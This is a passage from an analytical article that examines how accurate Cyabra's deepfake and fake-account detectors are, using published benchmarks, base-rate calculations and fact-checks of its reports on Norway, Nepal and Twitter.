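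The company has also contradicted itself about whether detectors can stay ahead of fakes. In its 2023 post on GenAI, it wrote that defensive technology "will always be" one step behind the people it is meant to stop, "by its very definition". In its 2025 launch post, it wrote that continuous development kept its model "one step ahead" of deepfake technology. Both posts were still online in the second half of 2026.

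The two statements conflict even if Cyabra's software improved, because the earlier one says "always" and "by definition". That statement was too sweeping, since a detector can sometimes recognize the output of a generator it has never seen, but it described a real difficulty. Developers can collect examples from a new generator only once it exists. To support the later claim, Cyabra would have to show that its model catches fakes from generators released after the model was trained, and the post included no such evidence.

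Cyabra has also been inconsistent about who makes the final decision. Brahmy told shareholders that Cyabra supplies evidence and "institutions retain judgment". But on its investor page, Cyabra advertises a verdict of "ignore", "monitor" or "mitigate", and a "defensible decision teams can execute immediately".

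## How accurate are the detectors?

Nobody outside Cyabra can say how accurate its detectors are. The launch posts for botbusters.ai and the deepfake detector, the deepfake product page and the press coverage give no detection rate, false positive rate or description of a test set, and they mention no independent test. Cyabra presumably has some figures, since it says it measures its models' recall and precision against its analysts' labels, but it has not released them.

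### Confidence figures and legal warnings

The closest thing to a recent accuracy figure is for fake accounts. In February 2026 Cyabra reported that 18,784 fake profiles had boosted the rapper Nicki Minaj's political posts on X. The Express Tribune's *Nicki Minaj’s social media reportedly amplified by 18,000 bots* (2026) reports that Cyabra was about 85% confident the profiles were fake. If 85% is the average probability that a flagged account is fake, Cyabra expected roughly 2,800 of the accounts to belong to real people. If it is Cyabra's confidence in the overall finding, the number of wrongly flagged accounts is unknown.

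In its prospectus, Cyabra warns investors that its algorithms "may be flawed" or may rest on biased or insufficient data. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Cyabra knows of a particular fault. Cyabra also warns of false positives, but that passage concerns viruses, spyware and categories of web address, so it reveals little about errors on photographs or social media accounts. Cyabra's lawyers may have adapted it from an antivirus company's filing.

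Because Cyabra keeps its methods secret, outsiders could find their weaknesses only by testing the software.

### Images and video

Researchers have tested other detectors, but their results are only indirect evidence of how accurate Cyabra's tools are. One of the most useful tests is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of media that people posted on social networks or submitted to a detection platform during 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

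Open-source detectors that had done well on older academic collections did far worse on this one. Their AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector whose AUC fell by half from 0.96 would score 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

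Commercial detectors did better. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that the best one classified 82% of items correctly, against 61% to 69% for three open-source models that had received extra training. They then raised the accuracy of one of the simpler open-source methods by 18 percentage points, to 81%, by choosing better training settings. A free method could therefore nearly match the best commercial product, so a detector that uses a secret method is not necessarily more accurate.

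An accuracy of 82% means 18 mistakes in every 100 items, but it does not show how many of those mistakes were genuine pictures labelled fake. A newspaper or a wrongly accused photographer would most want to know that number.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarizes several other tests that found large weaknesses in detectors, though its purpose is to present a new detector, so it may emphasize the failings of existing ones. Leading detectors did little better than chance on one set of AI-made images that had deceived people. In another test, simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. This is a serious problem on social networks, which often make such changes themselves.

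The 82% is not an estimate for PixelProof, which Cyabra launched after these results appeared and which may be better or worse than the products in the test. The test material dates from 2024, and fakes have changed since then, so the results cannot show how well a detector works on output from the image and video generators of late 2026.

### Text

Length and language affect how well a detector recognizes AI-written text. Abhimanyu Hans, a researcher who helped develop the detector Binoculars, commented on its results for *Who Wrote That?*, the Mozilla Foundation's evaluation of such tools. He said Binoculars worked best on English and on texts of about 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters, and less well on much shorter or longer texts.

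A standard post on X has at most 280 characters. Cyabra routinely analyzes short posts in many languages, but it has published no results by length or language. Its method may handle short posts better than Binoculars does, but a customer who wants to check posts in Tagalog would still need a test on Tagalog posts.

Hans also pointed out that older models such as GPT-2 had written much of the AI text in the evaluation. This could have affected the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught, but not how often it wrongly flagged human writing. Newer chatbots can make a detector's published detection rate outdated without changing its false positive rate on the same human texts.

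### Accounts

Researchers have studied bot detection for longer, and their experience shows that high test scores can mislead. MIT Sloan describes how Schutzman, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and his colleagues ran an off-the-shelf model on a set of Twitter data, and it sorted bots from people with 99% accuracy. They assumed they had done something wrong, but a second dataset gave similar results. The explanation was that models could do very well on accounts from the collection they had learned from and still make many errors on other accounts. A high score on Cyabra's own labelled sample would raise the same doubt about how its tools perform elsewhere.

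Botometer was once a popular tool for estimating whether a Twitter account was a bot. When researchers tested it on known accounts, it wrongly classified about half the members of the US Congress and 18% of Reuters journalists as bots, according to Graphika's *Don't Blame It on the Bots*. Graphika works in the same field as Cyabra and has a commercial interest in the view that automatic scores are not enough.

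Brahmy has admitted that Cyabra's product can misjudge real people. He told CNN that its algorithms would probably flag his grandmother because she jumps between topics, posts at unusual hours and makes many grammatical mistakes (Duffy and Fung, 2022, *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter*).

### Why the base rate matters

Even a good detector can give a misleading result when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate examines 10,000 accounts. The table shows the results if 5% of the accounts are fake and if 30% are.

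| | 5% really fake | 30% really fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 500 | 3,000 |
| Fake accounts flagged | 475 | 2,850 |
| Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | 475 | 350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 89% |
| Share of accounts reported as fake | 9.5% | 32% |

At the lower base rate, half the flagged accounts belong to real people, and the reported share of fakes is almost double the true share. The same detector's results are fairly accurate at the higher base rate.

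Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the reported share:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the first column this gives (9.5 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), which is 5%.

Cyabra considers 7% to 10% inauthentic activity normal in online conversation, according to International Business Times UK's *Over 18,000 Bot Accounts Allegedly Boosted Nicki Minaj's Pro-Trump Posts on X* (2026). If the hypothetical detector had produced those figures, the true shares after correction would be about 2% and 6%.

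The yardstick is also somewhat reassuring about false positives. If Cyabra's software flags at most 10% of accounts in ordinary conversations, it wrongly flags no more than about 10% of the genuine ones. This holds only if Cyabra used its own software to produce the range, which is unclear. The software could also make more mistakes in an angry political argument than in a discussion of holidays.

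### A test case from Norway

In August 2025, a month before Norway's parliamentary election, Cyabra reported a campaign of fake profiles against the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. According to Cyabra's post *The Coordinated Shadow Campaign Targeting Norway's Election* (2025), 34% of the profiles that focused on him between 8 June and 3 August were fake. The post gives no error margin.

Cyabra's published figure of 34% is compatible with different true shares of fake accounts, depending on the detector's error rates. With the hypothetical detector's error rates, the true share would be 32%, and about one flag in ten would be wrong. If the false positive rate were 20% and the detection rate 90%, the true share would be 20%, and nearly half the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

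In a rare outside check, the Norwegian fact-checking organization Faktisk.no concluded that at least four of twelve accounts Cyabra had presented as fake were authentic (*Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM*). Cyabra's report showed anonymized screenshots of the accounts' posts, but each image linked to the original post on X, and Faktisk.no followed the links.

One account belonged to Chris Vonholm, who used his full name and picture and had called Støre a "pathetic little man". A simple web search turned up his contact details, and he confirmed that he had written the post. Another user, "Martin", showed neither his name nor his face. Faktisk.no identified him within an hour by comparing photographs he had posted of his neighbourhood with maps and satellite images, and he confirmed that the account was his. Cyabra did not answer Faktisk.no's repeated questions.

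Faktisk.no's check established that Cyabra presented real people to the public as examples of fake profiles. Four errors in twelve do not establish that a third of Cyabra's flags were wrong, because the company chose the examples. It may have picked them for their colourful insults. If it picked the cases it was surest of, its other flags would presumably be less reliable. Faktisk.no also did not show that the other eight accounts were fake.

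Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, an adviser at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), told Faktisk.no that the report did not explain its methods or define a bot, so nobody could verify the findings. He also said that labelling accounts as bots if they post more than 50 messages a day would catch many very active people, while a limit of 1,000 would miss bots that imitate people well.

*Økende, komplekst og uoversiktlig*, FFI's own study of foreign influence around the election, found one case of coordinated inauthentic activity aimed at the vote, a network of seven anonymous TikTok profiles. The study does not support Cyabra's account of a much larger network, but it does not refute it either, because Cyabra's report concerned X and left open the possibility that Norwegians were behind the campaign.

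Cyabra's report on the protests in Nepal in September 2025 drew similar criticism. It classed about 34% of 3,685 sampled X profiles as inauthentic. Experts interviewed for *Israel-based AI report on Nepal Gen Z protest comes under scrutiny* (Ray, 2025) objected that Cyabra had neither defined "inauthentic" nor released the list of accounts. Judging by the three screenshots in the report, Cyabra may have counted anonymous users as fake. Rajib Subba, a cybersecurity researcher and former police officer, said that people in Nepal may hide their names to protect their jobs or their safety. He also thought the analysis had missed Nepali hashtags, metaphors and nuances of language.

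An ordinary polling margin of error would not have solved the problem, because it covers only the chance variation in which profiles are sampled. For a random sample of 3,685 profiles, it would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. If the software mistakes anonymous protesters for fakes, a larger sample will shrink the margin without correcting the mistake.

The Minaj report also put the fake share at about a third. The similar shares for a Norwegian politician, a Nepalese uprising and an American rapper could be a coincidence, or Cyabra may choose its most striking cases to publish. They could also arise if the detector often misjudges real people in heated arguments. Cyabra could help settle the question by publishing its error rates for such conversations.

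### The Twitter estimates of 2022

The best-known dispute over Cyabra's figures arose when Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter. Twitter had long maintained that bots made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users. In May 2022, Cyabra used public data to estimate that 13.7% of Twitter accounts were spam or bots. Musk's team then hired the company to repeat the analysis with data supplied by Twitter, and the estimate fell to 11%.

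A second firm working for Musk, CounterAction, estimated the share of fake accounts at 5.3%. The Washington Examiner's *Musk researchers failed to find enough bots* reports both firms' estimates. They became public when a Twitter lawyer cited them before a Delaware judge. The lawyer argued that neither supported Musk's claim that fake accounts were "wildly higher" than 5%, according to a Reuters report in International Business Times.

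Twitter's own figure is not directly comparable with Cyabra's 11%, because Cyabra could not identify which accounts Twitter counted as monetizable. Cyabra and CounterAction may also have defined a fake account differently. Even so, they gave the same client estimates of the same network that differed by a factor of two.

A modest difference in error rates could explain a gap of that size. If 5.3% of accounts were fake, a detector that caught 95% of them would report 11% if it also wrongly flagged about 6% of the genuine ones. There is no evidence that this happened, but it shows why a figure like 11% should be reported with a false positive rate.

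Cyabra's estimate had a confidence level of about 80%, and CounterAction's had one of 90%. A confidence level normally belongs to a range, such as "between 9% and 13%", but Duffy and Fung give no range for either estimate. Brahmy connected the 80% with the limits of using algorithms to judge accounts, which suggests that it described the verdicts on individual accounts. If so, it would not measure how far off the 11% total might be.

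### Can more signals or human analysts correct the errors?

Cyabra can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that its platform does not rely on a single detector and that analysts can review what the software finds. A second check can help a great deal. If two checks each had the hypothetical error rates used above, their errors were unrelated, and the platform flagged an account only when both agreed, then among 10,000 accounts of which 5% are fake, it would correctly flag 451 and wrongly flag 24. About 95% of its flags would be right, compared with half for a single check.

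The accuracy gained from combining signals depends on their errors being unrelated. If one check wrongly flags a real person for posting at odd hours and another flags her for changing the subject, the second check has not corrected the first one's mistake. Cyabra's signals overlap in a similar way, because several of its signs of coordination depend on earlier verdicts about individual accounts. The company has published no comparison of its error rates with and without the extra signals.

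In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, commercial detectors were less accurate than forensic analysts, which gives some support to the case for human analysts. But these analysts were specialists examining images, video and audio, so the result does not show that analysts are equally good at judging accounts.

Faktisk.no's investigation shows that checking accounts by hand is useful but slow. Faktisk.no found Vonholm without special software and identified Martin in an hour. Cyabra reported 269 fake profiles spreading criticism of Støre, and spending an hour on each would have taken one person almost seven working weeks. Checking a random sample of thirty would have taken less than a week and given a rough idea of the error rate.

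Analysts cannot always be sure how many of Cyabra's labels are right, because they may not know who runs the labelled accounts. Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Cyabra reported on the race for governor of Georgia. At times, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another. Cyabra did not determine who ran the accounts or whether they were in the United States.

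The Norwegian errors occurred when Cyabra still relied on trained analysts for work that its AI agent can now do. It is not known whether an analyst reviewed the twelve examples, but any review that took place failed to catch the errors. Customers who rely on the agent will have to arrange any human check themselves.
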